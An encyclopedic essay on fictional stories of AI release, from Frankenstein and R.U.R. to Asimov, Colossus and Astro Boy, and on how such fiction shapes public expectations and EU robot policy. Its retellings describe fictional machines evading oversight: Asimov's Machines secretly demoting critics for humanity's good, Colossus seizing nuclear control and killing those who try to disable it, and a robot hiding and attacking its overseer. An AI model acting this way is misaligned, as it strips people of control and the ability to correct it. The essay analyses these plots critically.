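# Fictional depictions of AI release and the public imagination of AI risk

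## What a release story is, and how stories can change expectations

People have told stories about intelligent machines for nearly three thousand years. In Homer's *Iliad*, the smith god Hephaestus makes golden attendants who can think and speak, and who serve him faithfully. Rumour in medieval Europe later credited the scholars Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste with a bronze head that could answer any question. The stories about it end in mishap, sometimes with a terrified layman destroying the head. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, traces a link between artificial intelligence (AI) and "Promethean hubris" to such tales. The phrase refers to the pride of mortals who take a power that belongs to gods.

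Many modern stories about AI center on a scene in which proud and frightened makers let a powerful machine loose. *Release* is the moment when makers give an AI the power to act in the world beyond their direct control, by switching it on, connecting it, selling it or letting it out. A *release story* is a story whose plot depends on that moment. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) supplied the model, although its creature is made of flesh. This working definition excludes much fiction about AI. In E.T.A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman* (1816), a young man loves an automaton and goes mad when he learns what she is, but nobody has given her the power to act beyond her makers' control. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines called Minds govern a society, begin long after any release.

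### The five stages

A release story has five stages, though an author may hurry through one or tell it in flashback. In the first, the *making*, someone builds an artificial being to do work, to win a war, or to prove that it can be done. The builders show pride at this stage, usually by believing that they must understand the being because they built it.

The *decision to release* comes next. Pride makes the makers want to release the machine. Fear of the machine leads them to add a rule or an off switch, or to keep it locked up a little longer, while fear of a rival makes them hurry. The same character often does both, which is why the scene works so well as drama.

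The *first surprise* comes next, when the machine does something that nobody planned. This can be an act of violence or just an unexpected question. In the *reckoning*, the makers respond, usually by trying to take back control, and discover whether they can and whether they needed to. The *settlement* is the lasting arrangement this leaves between people and AI, which can be anything from human extinction to a shared household.

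Two patterns share the first three stages and differ at the reckoning. In the *cautionary pattern*, the fear is justified but comes too late, so the makers lose control and the story ends in disaster or a narrow escape. In the *hopeful pattern*, the fear proves unfounded or the characters get over it, and people and AI end up living together.

Both patterns need the surprise. Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots built-in Laws to keep them safe, and Kanta Dihal, a Cambridge researcher on AI in fiction, remarks in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" Dihal adds in a lecture that an imagined machine needs humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and that those same qualities give it the autonomy to refuse. Someone who has watched fifty release stories has therefore seen fifty machines depart from the plan because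 the plot required it, which is no evidence of how often real machines do so.

### Four hopes and the fears paired with them

The makers in these stories want something from the machine. Dihal and the philosopher Stephen Cave grouped such wishes in English-language Western stories about AI into four hopes, each paired with a fear. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) puts all eight into plain language for a survey of the British public, roughly as follows.

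| Hope | What AI might do | Paired fear | What might happen instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Transform medicine so that we live forever | Inhumanity | We become more machine than human |
| Ease | Take over our daily tasks | Obsolescence | Machines replace us, above all at work |
| Gratification | Be the perfect friend, always ready to listen | Alienation | We prefer machines to each other |
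| Dominance | Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us |

The television series *Westworld* covers the first pair. Its robots struggle to become conscious, but Critical Posthumanism's *Westworld and the Robotic Imagination* recounts that by the second season human minds are also being put into machines to achieve digital immortality. Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) covers ease and obsolescence, with machines that do everything and people who have nothing left to do. Quillette's *Robots, Rats and Hoverchairs* (2023) discusses the film alongside Elon Musk's prediction, in an interview with the British prime minister Rishi Sunak, of a world where "no job is needed". In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his operating system, which gives him the attention he wants and draws him further from other people. *The Terminator* (1984) covers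 the fourth pair, with a defence system that becomes self-aware and starts a war against the humans it was supposed to protect.

The pairs fit the five stages closely. The makers have the hope in mind when they decide to release, and they meet the fear at the reckoning. The difference between the two is control. Participants at one of the workshops behind the Royal Society report heard an analysis of over 100,000 film subtitles, in which control, or the loss of it, kept recurring in films about AI.

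### Picturing a future and expecting it

The word "influence" covers two different effects that such stories can have on people. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), a study based on interviews with students in Budapest, separates *imagination*, what a person can picture, from *expectation*, what the person thinks likely. One can be strong while the other is almost absent. One person may describe a robot war street by street and put its chance near zero, while another may be sure that AI will improve life but have little to describe beyond shorter hospital queues.

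A film can give people details for imagining an AI release without changing how likely they think one is. It supplies a *narrative template*, a familiar plot whose roles and turning points people borrow to picture the future. Public talk about killer robots is evidence about these templates, but researchers have to ask separately what people expect.

### Four accounts of how fiction might work

Psychologists have studied *absorption* most closely. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) uses "transportation" for the state in which a reader's attention, feelings and mental images are all focused on a story. An absorbed reader raises fewer objections, experiences events almost as if they were real, and becomes attached to characters, whose views then influence the reader. In the paper's first experiment, with 97 participants, more absorbed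 readers agreed more with beliefs that the story implied. This could be because people who already agree are easier to absorb, so a fourth experiment, with 258 participants, used reading instructions to alter absorption directly. Where absorption fell, agreement fell too. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

If this account holds for AI, a single film should shift beliefs soon after viewing, the shift should be largest in the most absorbed viewers, and knowing that the film is fiction should not protect anyone from it. But Green and Brock's participants answered questions about a short text they had just read, so the results may not extend to opinions about technology years after seeing a film. In *Narrative Transportation*, a review of later research, Green and Appel (2024) also suggest that a story that contradicts people's own experience may make them more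 critical and less absorbed. If so, a film about AI should influence people who use AI every day less than people who have never used it.

A second account holds that *long exposure* to a genre changes expectations. On this account, a single film has little effect, but many films over a lifetime teach viewers what normally happens when somebody builds a thinking machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of disputes about AI risk, records two speakers who hold that a century of robot-takeover fiction has taught people to see takeover as a "logical progression". If the account is right, heavy viewers of science fiction should have different expectations from light viewers, whatever they watched last, and one more film should add little. This is hard to test because viewers choose their films. A survey that finds more worry among science fiction fans cannot by itself show whether the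 films made them worried or worried people like the films.

The political scientists J. Furman Daniel III and Paul Musgrave proposed a third mechanism in 2017, in which fiction becomes stored *experience*. People remember scenes from novels and films much as they remember real events, and draw on them when a real situation looks similar. The editor of the journal that published them wrote in *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2018) that fictional narratives "mix with, and crowd out, factual knowledge". Daniel and Musgrave's main case is the effect of Clancy's thrillers on officials of the Reagan and Bush years. They also cite the television series *24*, whose scenes of successful torture so impressed American military interrogators that officials asked the producers, without success, to show torture failing. On this account, fiction should matter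 most where people have the least real experience, and for most of the history of AI almost nobody had any experience of a powerful machine. Fiction should also leave traces, such as factual errors that come from a particular book.

The fourth account gives fiction the smallest role. Stories may serve as conversational *shorthand*, so that someone who says "like *The Terminator*" avoids a long explanation and may not believe any of the story. Vicsek and Pinter take this idea from Jenny Kitzinger and a colleague, who found that members of British focus groups used fiction to illustrate points about new technologies more than as a source of fact. If this account is right, references to a film should be common, even among people who have not seen it, and their expectations should change little or not at all. Shorthand also works only if listeners know the reference. In *Popular Culture Matters*,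 from a symposium on Daniel and Musgrave's article, Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues (2019) recall that the Pentagon had to screen *The Battle of Algiers* in 2003 because so few officers knew it.

A story used as shorthand can still have political effects. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists writing in Good Authority, describe an "enabling effect", in which political actors make a course of action easier to pursue by bringing a shared story into public debate. This would not require anyone to believe the story is true.

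### Reasoning from fictional evidence

The best-known argument that stories should not change expectations comes from *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote it after finding that, more than half the time, people first responded to any mention of the subject by bringing up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Fictional evidence is an invented event that someone treats in an argument as if it had been observed.

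Yudkowsky argues that even a careful science fiction writer has to entertain, which skews the futures that reach the screen. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observes that hardly anyone makes films in which humanity goes extinct without warning, because they would be no fun to watch, however likely the event.

Yudkowsky argues that correcting for that bias would not be enough, because a story cannot express uncertainty. He parodies the attempt with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. A real author must choose one weapon and one version of every other detail, and the audience then remembers all those choices by a short title, as if they were a single idea.

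He then argues that most of the work of prediction is narrowing the possibilities to a short list. One bit of evidence halves the possibilities still open, so picking one future out of 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely ones takes 100 bits. After 98 bits, four candidates remain, and two more bits identify the right one. Someone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" has put a very specific future on the short list without gathering any of the evidence needed to narrow the possibilities that far. The numbers are illustrative, and the argument does not depend on them.

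The opening question also shapes the discussion that follows. *The Matrix* brings to mind armies and a long struggle, so people ask who would win rather than how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much the outcome depends on how its makers set it up.

Finally, Yudkowsky claims that a story can influence how people think even when they don't believe it. Viewers of the *Terminator* films did not hide in shelters on 29 August 1997, the date the series gives for nuclear war, so they evidently did not take the films as prophecy. Yet they bring up that war as they might bring up a war on another planet, as a precedent that may or may not repeat itself. "The movie is not believed, but it is available," Yudkowsky writes. He admits to doing this himself. When someone cited a weak character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he indignantly answered that the character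 had lost most of his hardware, and then noticed that he was defending a fictional character's record.

This last claim is the weakest part of the case, because it rests mainly on Yudkowsky's own conversations. The earlier steps are logical and hold regardless of what audiences do. They also count equally against the hopeful pattern, because a machine in a novel is not an observation, whether it is kind or murderous.

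Defenders of fiction answer that a story can show a possibility without giving its probability. Sarah Dillon, who helped lead the Cambridge and Royal Society project, calls science fiction a body of "thought experiments" in *From Homer to HAL* and wants people to treat it as "an important dataset". *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction (2024)* adds that fiction lets the public reason about a scenario, so people can dismiss an unfounded fear or consider one that at first sounded far-fetched.

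The reply succeeds for one kind of argument. If an engineer says that a certain rule makes a robot safe in every case, a single coherent story in which the robot obeys the rule and still does harm is enough to raise a real objection, however improbable the story is. The word "dataset" goes too far unless it means data about what people have imagined. A story can also be coherent even if its events could not happen, as in many novels about time travel. A story can suggest a possibility, but someone then has to check by other means whether it could happen and how likely it is.

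### Three standards of proof for policy

Claims that a film changed government policy should be sorted by strength. The easiest to prove is that someone mentioned the story. For instance, Asimov's Laws appear in a 100-page US Navy report, a fact Dihal finds "slightly terrifying". This shows that the report's writers knew the Laws and expected readers to know them. The shorthand account predicts such references even where the fiction changed nothing.

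Showing that a story *drew attention to a problem* requires more evidence. The record should contain a question, hearing or study that came after the story and referred to it, from people who had shown no sign of interest in the problem before. A story can draw attention to a problem even if it was wrong about the problem and did not change what officials decided.

The hardest claim to establish is that a story *changed a decision*, meaning that without it the outcome would have been different. A historain has to know what officials were already planning, who else was pressing them and what else happened that month. A draft of the policy dated before the screening would refute the claim, even if the official sincerely remembers being influenced by the film. Valerie Hudson, a scholar of foreign policy, objects in *Popular Culture Matters* that public admissions of influence seem inadequate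 as proof, given how many stories any one person knows. Daniel and Musgrave themselves expect the influence of any single text to be slight in the aggregate, though they warn against assuming that it is zero.

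## Frankenstein, R.U.R., Asimov and Colossus: how the release story took shape

### A creature whose maker runs away

Mary Shelley began *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* in the wet summer of 1816, on holiday near Geneva, after Lord Byron proposed that everyone in the party write a ghost story. A London firm published it anonymously in January 1818. Her husband Percy wrote the preface, which disclaims "the remotest degree of serious faith" in manufactured life and presents it as a device for showing human passions. Many readers have since used the book as a forecast, though neither Mary nor Percy offered it as one.

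Victor Frankenstein, a student at Ingolstadt, spends nearly two years making his creature and imagines a new species that will bless him as its creator. He builds the body eight feet tall because small parts slow him down, and its size later helps to terrify the people who meet it.

Victor's creature gets loose because he deserts it; he never really decides to release it. When it opens its eyes, its face disgusts him and he runs out of the room. He comes back the next day with a friend, finds the apartment empty, and claps his hands for joy.

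Victor's first surprise is the news that his little brother has been strangled. Justine, a young woman of the household, is tried for the murder. During the trial, Victor wonders whether "the result of my curiosity and lawless devices" will cause two deaths. He keeps quiet about the creature, and Justine is hanged. The creature later asks for a mate and promises to disappear with her into South America. Victor agrees, then tears the half-finished mate apart. "You are my creator, but I am your master", the creature tells him in Shelley's revised text of 1831. It then kills Victor's closest friend and his bride. Victor dies in the Arctic while hunting the creature, which leaves to burn itself to death.

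On the common reading, Victor's fault was to make the creature at all. John Jordan, who writes about technology, takes this view in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, where humans "pay the price for aspiring to play God". Parts of the novel support this reading. Victor tells the explorer Walton to learn from his example how dangerous knowledge can be, and Walton, who has been driving his crew towards the Pole, turns back.

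The rival reading blames Victor for deserting the creature. Shelley took her epigraph from *Paradise Lost*, where Adam asks his Maker whether he ever requested to be made. The creature claims that it was good until misery made it a fiend, and the order of events supports this. It secretly gathers firewood for a poor family and teaches itself to read. It turns violent only after that family has beaten it and a man has shot it for pulling a girl out of a river. On his deathbed, Victor admits that he owed the creature happiness and well-being, although he thinks his duty to other people came first. According to Marymount University's edition of the 1818 text, Victor's own pride is to blame in that first version, but in Shelley's 1831 revision he is more at the mercy of fate, and the epigraph is gone.

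The desertion reading explains more of the plot, but most of the evidence for the creature's early kindness comes from the creature itself, while it is trying to persuade Victor to make it a companion. The people who beat and shot it were also strangers, and Victor might not have been able to restrain them even if he had been more devoted. The making reading better explains the second creature. Victor reasons that the female would be a thinking being and might reject "a compact made before her creation". He stops before release because he cannot bind her, and the book leaves open whether he is right.

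The two readings lead to different advice about AI. Nobody should build such a machine if the fault is in making it, but if the fault is in deserting it, the makers may build it as long as they watch it, teach it and answer for it after release.

### A product that nobody will stop selling

Karel Čapek, a Czech writer appalled by the mechanized killing of the First World War, made the creator a company instead of a lone student. His play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* opened in Prague in January 1921, and Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair prepared the English version (1923). The word "robot" comes from *robota*, Czech for drudgery or forced labor. Seton Hill University's guide to the play, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, credits the word to Karel's brother Josef. The play's Robots are made of living tissue, which the factory mixes in vats from a chemical substitute for protoplasm.

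Čapek divides the role of maker between two characters. Old Rossum wants to create a man to prove that God is unnecessary. His successor, young Rossum, is an engineer who strips out whatever does not help with work, such as playing the piano or feeling happy. In an interview that Jordan quotes, Čapek said of the younger man, "He is not concerned to prove, but to manufacture." This weakens Jordan's claim that humanity in the play dies for playing God. Old Rossum, who wanted to replace God, dies alone in his laboratory having produced only failures, and the catastrophe comes from the business of making robots.

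In R.U.R., the release begins before the play opens and continues with every shipment of Robots. A Robot costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and replaces two and a half workmen. Running one costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food. Busman, the business manager, explains that any factory that does not buy Robots will fail. Domin, the general manager, sincerely expects them to abolish poverty within ten years and free everyone from toil.

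The Robots' first unexpected behavior looks like a manufacturing fault. Now and then one throws down its work and gnashes its teeth, and the managers send it to the stamping mill to be ground up. Helena Glory, who has come to the island for a Humanity League, thinks it is a sign of a soul. She marries Domin and stays.

Ten years later, workers in America have risen against the Robots, and other people have given the Robots guns to put down the uprising. Governments have since bought Robots as soldiers, and one Robot army has killed more than 700,000 civilians. Human births have stopped. The universities petition for lower production, but Dr. Gall, the head of research, tells Helena that the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and manufacturers are ordering Robots "like mad". He adds that anyone who proposed stopping altogether would be stoned. When the Robots revolt, Domin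 plans more factories so that each country will make Robots of its own color and language, which will hate one another and leave people alone.

While the Robots surround the house, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Gall confesses that he secretly altered some Robots to make them more irritable and more human, and Helena says he did it because she begged him to. Alquist, the builder, blames all of them for pursuing profit and progress. Busman thinks Gall altered too few Robots to matter, only a few hundred, or about one in every million. He blames the sheer number of Robots, and says "It's the demand that controls the output." The plot supports both Gall's explanation and Busman's. Radius, who leads the revolt, is one of the Robots Gall altered, but he would have had no army if customers had not bought Robots and armed them.

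The managers believe they still have a means of control, because the Robots cannot reproduce and the only formula for making them is in Domin's safe. But Helena burned it that morning, hoping to close the factory so that people could have children again. Busman goes out to bribe the Robots with half a billion in cash and dies on the fence his colleagues electrified. The Robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

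A year later the Robots have dug a billion tons of coal that nobody needs. Eight million of them have died, and within twenty years none will be left. Alquist, the last man on earth, cannot recover the formula. Then two of Gall's Robots, Primus and a girl named after Helena, each offer to die on the dissecting table in the other's place, and Alquist lets them go. The 1923 version ends there, with the words "Adam—Eve". Selver had toned the ending down considerably, according to Seton Hill University. In David Wyllie's later translation, Čapek's *R.U.R.* closes with Alquist reading from Genesis and crying out that "life will not perish", after admitting that "It's only we that have passed away."

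The ending offers hope for the Robots but no settlement between them and humanity, so the play fits the cautionary pattern, even though it may comfort audiences. Čapek protested that critics paid too much attention to the machines, since he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots".

### The Frankenstein complex and the Three Laws

Isaac Asimov, an American biochemist and science fiction writer, grew up reading magazine stories that repeated this plot and became tired of it. In *The Rest of the Robots*, he retells *Frankenstein* as the tale of a monster who finds no place among people and "in his misery, turns upon the scientist". He objected to the moral that later writers drew from it. He argued that knowledge is dangerous, but that people deal with dangerous things by adding safeguards, such as hilts on knives and banisters on stairs. He considered the fear that any artificial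 being must turn on its maker irrational, and called it the *Frankenstein complex*. In his stories, this fear leads governments to ban most robots from the Earth.

His fictional manufacturer, U.S. Robots, therefore builds three Laws into every robot's brain:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. It must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
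3. It must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break either of the first two.

Asimov's Laws are strictly ranked. A robot must put human life above any order, however forceful, and obey orders even at the expense of its own survival, so it will walk into a furnace if someone tells it to.

In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947), later collected in *I, Robot* (1950), the company weakens the First Law. Researchers on a space station work near gamma rays that are harmless to people in short doses but destroy robot brains. Ordinary robots keep ruining themselves by rushing in to rescue the researchers. To keep the project moving, the company secretly supplies a few robots with only the first half of the Law, so they may not injure anyone but may stand by while someone comes to harm. When an angry physicist tells one of them, Nestor 10, to get lost, it treats this as an order and hides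 among 62 identical-looking robots that have the full Law.

Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, wants to destroy all 63 robots and explains how one with the shortened Law could still harm a person. It could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight, so that letting go would not itself injure him. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it, because nothing in the shortened Law would oblige it to act. The remaining half of the Law therefore depends on the missing half. Calvin adds that robots are stronger and cleverer than the people who give them orders, and that only the First Law keeps their resentment in check. Her colleague Peter Bogert accuses her of a "Frankenstein Complex" and insists that the company has only modified the Law.

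Her tests keep failing. She has a weight fall towards a man, expecting Nestor 10 alone to sit still, but all 63 robots leap up to save him. She repeats the test with the robots believing that a deadly electric current lies in their way. This time none of them moves, because Nestor 10 has persuaded the others that a robot that dies on the way saves nobody. Finally she sits under the weight herself and tells the robots that gamma rays lie between them and her. The rays are actually harmless infrared. Only Nestor 10 has the training to recognize this, so it alone gets up. It then attacks her, because its orders were to stay lost and she has found it. Her colleagues destroy it with real gamma rays.

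Asimov, who coined the term "Frankenstein complex", wrote a story in which the character accused of having it is right. The engineers had a working safeguard, removed part of it to meet a production need, and assumed the rest would work as before.

### A quiet takeover in "The Evitable Conflict"

The last story in *I, Robot*, published in 1950, has no scene of release. By 2052, four great computers called the Machines, one for each region of the world, plan the global economy. Officially they only give advice, but people have come to follow it because it works, and nobody can name the day control passed to the Machines. War and unemployment have ended.

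Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, has noticed small failures. The LitCharts study guide to *I, Robot* lists a Mexican canal two months behind schedule, a shortfall at the Almaden mercury mines and layoffs at a hydroponics plant. Byerley fears that the Machines "are starting to glitch", as Deseret News (2026) put it when introducing the story. He then learns that men in charge of the failing operations belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects them of ignoring the Machines' instructions and wants to ban the Society.

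Calvin tells him that there is no fault and no successful sabotage. The Machines know who disobeys them and allow for it in their calculations. Each small failure removes an opponent from his post or reduces his influence, and does very little other damage. She infers that the Machines have widened the First Law from a single human being to humanity. Humanity would suffer if it lost them, so they gently move their enemies out of the way. They will not explain this to anyone because doing so would hurt people's pride.

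"How horrible!" Byerley says, objecting that mankind has lost its say in its own future. "Perhaps how wonderful!" Calvin answers. She says mankind never had a say, because economic forces and the fortunes of war, which nobody understood, had always decided its future. Now the Machines understand those forces, she argues, and every conflict has become "evitable", or avoidable.

Calvin's reply is weaker than she suggests. Depressions and droughts ruin people indiscriminately, whereas the Machines pick out their critics and demote them. Her account also can't be checked. She admits that no human knows what the ultimate good of humanity is, so a Machine that was wrong about it, or served some other end, would produce the same prosperity and silence. Asimov gives her the last word in the argument, but not everyone has found this reassuring or even interesting. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable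 Conflict"*, a classroom summary, describes "an idyllic society", while Asimov Reviews calls the story weak and describes Byerley as "vaguely disturbed" at the end.

The settlement fits neither the cautionary nor the hopeful pattern well, because people have permanently lost control but live better than ever.

### Colossus and the promise of love

The British writer D. F. Jones presented a much harsher version of the same bargain in his novel *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). The film follows the five stages closely. Dr. Charles Forbin has built a computer, Colossus, to command all of America's nuclear missiles, on the theory that a machine without fear or anger will never start a war by mistake. He switches it on inside a mountain, walks out and seals the entrance behind a barrier of lethal radiation. The barrier is a safety feature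 meant to keep enemies from sabotaging the machine, but it also keeps Forbin out.

The American president proudly announces Colossus on television. Within minutes, while its makers are still celebrating, Colossus reports that there is another system. The Soviet Union has built a counterpart, Guardian, which American intelligence had missed. The two machines ask to be linked, begin by exchanging multiplication tables and soon reach mathematics that no human can follow. The alarmed governments cut the link, and each machine launches a missile. The governments restore the link, but too late to save a Soviet town.

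From then on the makers try to take back control and fail each time. Colossus puts Forbin under constant surveillance, has his Soviet colleague killed, and orders the execution of two programmers who tried to overload it. Technicians disarm warheads under cover of routine maintenance, but Colossus has known all along and detonates two missiles in their silos as punishment. At one point Forbin says that *Frankenstein* ought to be required reading for all scientists.

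In its closing broadcast, Colossus offers people peace if they obey it. It also promises to end famine and disease, and says they will lose only "the emotion of pride". It tells Forbin that people will in time regard it "not only with respect and awe, but with love", and he answers that this will never happen.

Colossus and Asimov's Machines both end war, treat human pride as the main obstacle, and cannot be removed, but they deal with resistance differently. The Machines arrange for an opponent to lose his job and never mention it, while Colossus kills him and announces it. Colossus's enforced peace is crueler, but the people living under it at least know what governs them and can hate it, whereas most people under the Machines do not know there is anything to resist.

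Neither machine malfunctions. Forbin built the system he wanted, one that would prevent war and that nobody could interfere with. His mistake was to make the release irreversible before he had seen the machine do anything. A viewer could reasonably conclude from the film that a powerful system needs a trial period and a working off switch. The film also suggests, with less basis, that a machine will seize power within minutes of being switched on, because the plot has to move that fast to fit into 100 minutes.

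### The European Parliament cites the stories

Three of these four authors appear in a resolution that the European Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017. The resolution asked the Commission, which alone can propose EU laws, for legislation on robots. The vote was 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the summary in the Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) mentions Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion's living statue, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robot in its first recital, or introductory clause, but only to show that "people have fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines". A later recital says that Asimov's Laws must apply to the designers, producers and operators of robots, "since those laws cannot be converted into machine code".

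The literary references in Parliament's resolution are careless. Members credited Karel Čapek with the word "robot", which his brother coined. A footnote attributes Asimov's Laws to the story "Runaround" and dates it to 1943 instead of 1942. The footnote also includes a law numbered zero, which is not in that story and says that a robot may not harm humanity or let it come to harm. The Machines take charge on this principle in "The Evitable Conflict", but Asimov gave it its number only in the 1980s. Parliament therefore cited a rule that lets fictional machines overrule people in the same resolution in which it insisted on human control over intelligent machines "at all times".

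The practical requests draw little on any of this. Members wanted a register of advanced robots, a European agency, compulsory insurance modelled on car insurance, and a fund to compensate uninsured victims. An annex contained a code of conduct for engineers, based on four principles familiar from medical ethics, and advised designers to fit "kill switches". The most controversial item, one of six options the Commission was to study, was that the most sophisticated robots might in the long run become "electronic persons" with a legal duty to compensate for any damage they caused. The resolution held that, for the present, responsibility had to lie with a human.

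Lawyers mocked the opening. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), from a British society for technology law, asked which century had inspired the legislators. A reply reported by The Parliament Magazine raised a more substantial objection, that EU rules on machinery, product safety and aviation already covered robots. In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter to the Commission opposing electronic personhood. They traced the idea partly to "a robot perception distorted by Science-Fiction".

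Their legal objections, mainly that manufacturers could avoid liability by shifting it to robots, were strong. Their charge about science fiction is harder to prove. The resolution links the electronic person to insurance and compensation, and company law had long recognized legal persons that are not human. Members may also have had Asimov's robots in mind, but the wording can be explained without them.

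The dates are also evidence against a large role for fiction. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robots in 2015. *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for that committee, gives developments in robotics and AI as the reason. The group delivered its draft of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016) on 31 May 2016, with Frankenstein already in the first recital. This shows that someone mentioned the stories, which meets only the lowest standard of proof. There is no sign that a story drew the committee's attention to robots or changed what it asked for. The final text even played down the effect of robots on jobs, the subject on which Čapek had most to teach. As JD Supra reported, the majority refused to include the rapporteur's concerns about jobs, though it did ask the Commission to monitor employment.

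The Commission could refuse if it gave reasons, as EUbusiness explained before the vote, and it did not propose the robot law that Parliament had requested. Several of the ideas still have counterparts in later legislation, especially the AI Act of 2024, which puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or policing.

| Parliament's idea in 2017 | Counterpart in later EU law |
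|---|---|
| Kill switches | The AI Act requires that human overseers be able to halt a high-risk system, with a stop button or something similar |
| A "black box" recording what a robot does and why | High-risk systems must log events automatically |
| A register of advanced robots | An EU database lists many high-risk systems |
| Robots that people can recognize as robots | Providers must generally let people know when they are dealing with an AI |
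| A European agency | No separate agency, but an AI Office inside the Commission |
| New liability rules | A 2024 directive on defective products covers software, including AI; the Commission dropped a separate AI liability proposal in 2025 |
| Compulsory insurance and a compensation fund | None |
| Electronic persons | None; Parliament itself found legal personality for AI unnecessary in 2020 |

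The resolution may have helped to put such measures on the agenda, but these similarities do not prove that it caused the later rules. Factory machines had emergency stops and aircraft had black boxes long before 2017, and the Commission consulted its own expert group before drafting the AI Act. The ideas that survived do not depend on *Frankenstein*, *R.U.R.* or Asimov, and the idea that critics blamed on science fiction did not become law.

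## Astro Boy, the Culture and Her: stories in which people and AI live together

An author who wants a story to end with people and machines sharing the world has to make the machines turn out well. Osamu Tezuka gave Astro Boy a good heart and a good guardian. Iain M. Banks made the Culture's superhuman Minds curious about people, and in Spike Jonze's *Her* the machines love their users and then leave. These choices make the endings possible, but each leaves out something that someone building a real AI would need to know.

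### The robot boy whose maker sold him

Tezuka, a Japanese comics artist, first drew the robot boy Atom, called Astro Boy in English, as a minor character in a 1951 serial. His editor asked for a new series starring the boy as a robot who would laugh, cry and get angry for the sake of justice. The series ran in a boys' magazine from 1952 to 1968, and the 1963 television version set off Japan's first boom in animated series.

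*Astro Boy* opens much as *Frankenstein* does. Dr. Tenma, who heads the Ministry of Science, loses his son Tobio in a road accident and has the ministry build a robot in the boy's likeness. He loves it until he notices that it does not grow. Then he sells it to a circus, where it reluctantly fights other robots, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Astro Boy*. The sale is the story's AI release, in which Tenma hands a 100,000-horsepower machine to a showman because it has disappointed him as a son.

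Tenma's successor, Professor Ochanomizu, finds Atom at the circus, becomes his guardian, builds him robot parents and sends him to primary school. Atom takes no revenge and spends the rest of the series protecting people. This seems to support the reading of *Frankenstein* that blames Victor for deserting his creature, since here someone else takes the creature in. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, credit Ochanomizu's guidance for Atom's fight against crime and injustice.

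But guidance can't be the whole explanation. Atom is already gentle in the circus, where he has been treated about as badly as Shelley's creature and Ochanomizu has not yet taught him anything. Tenma did not plan this gentleness and hardly noticed it; Tezuka made Atom good because his editor had asked for a hero.

The coexistence in Astro Boy is also incomplete. Robots in the manga have won only "(limited) human rights", according to Comics Review's *Osama Tezuka's Astro Boy volume 10*, and EBSCO's *Astro Boy* describes a hero who is still fighting for more. Police Inspector Tawashi suspects a robot whenever something goes wrong, and he has suspected Atom several times. The stories never fully explain why robots so much stronger than people put up with this, and the peace depends heavily on Atom's patience.

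### Whether Astro Boy made Japan friendlier to robots

*Global AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI's effects on society, describes a popular claim that Japanese people may associate robots with Astro Boy and so hesitate less about living with them. The character is indeed loved in Japan. The foreign ministry named him its envoy for safe overseas travel in 2007, and *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014) adds that one Japanese city lists him as a registered citizen. But *Global AI Ethics* also reports that most Japanese families are rather unwilling to let robots care for elderly relatives.

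If the claim is right, Japanese people should be more positive about robots than people elsewhere, especially about humanlike robots with feelings. The best support is *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*, by Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn. Early in 2014 they gave the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire to 100 people in each country, half in their twenties and half in their fifties. The British had clearly more negative feelings about humanoid robots, and nationality accounted for about 11% of the variation in the answers. The two countries did not differ overall in the benefits they expected, though young British people expected more than any other group.

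That survey also found little support for a rival explanation, which credits Japan's religions because Shinto holds that spirits can live in objects, whereas Christianity reserves the creation of people for God. British respondents were no more likely than Japanese ones to call humanoid robots blasphemous, and religious commitment did not predict respondents' attitudes.

Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, found less support for the stereotype. They asked 467 people from seven countries 14 questions about robots. The 59 Americans were the least negative about dealing with robots. The 135 Japanese were close to them and much less negative than the Germans. The Japanese were, on average, the most uneasy about robots and emotion, the quality Tezuka's editor had wanted in Atom, but only their difference from the Germans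 was statistically significant, and barely. About half the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the results are a poor guide to public opinion in any of these countries.

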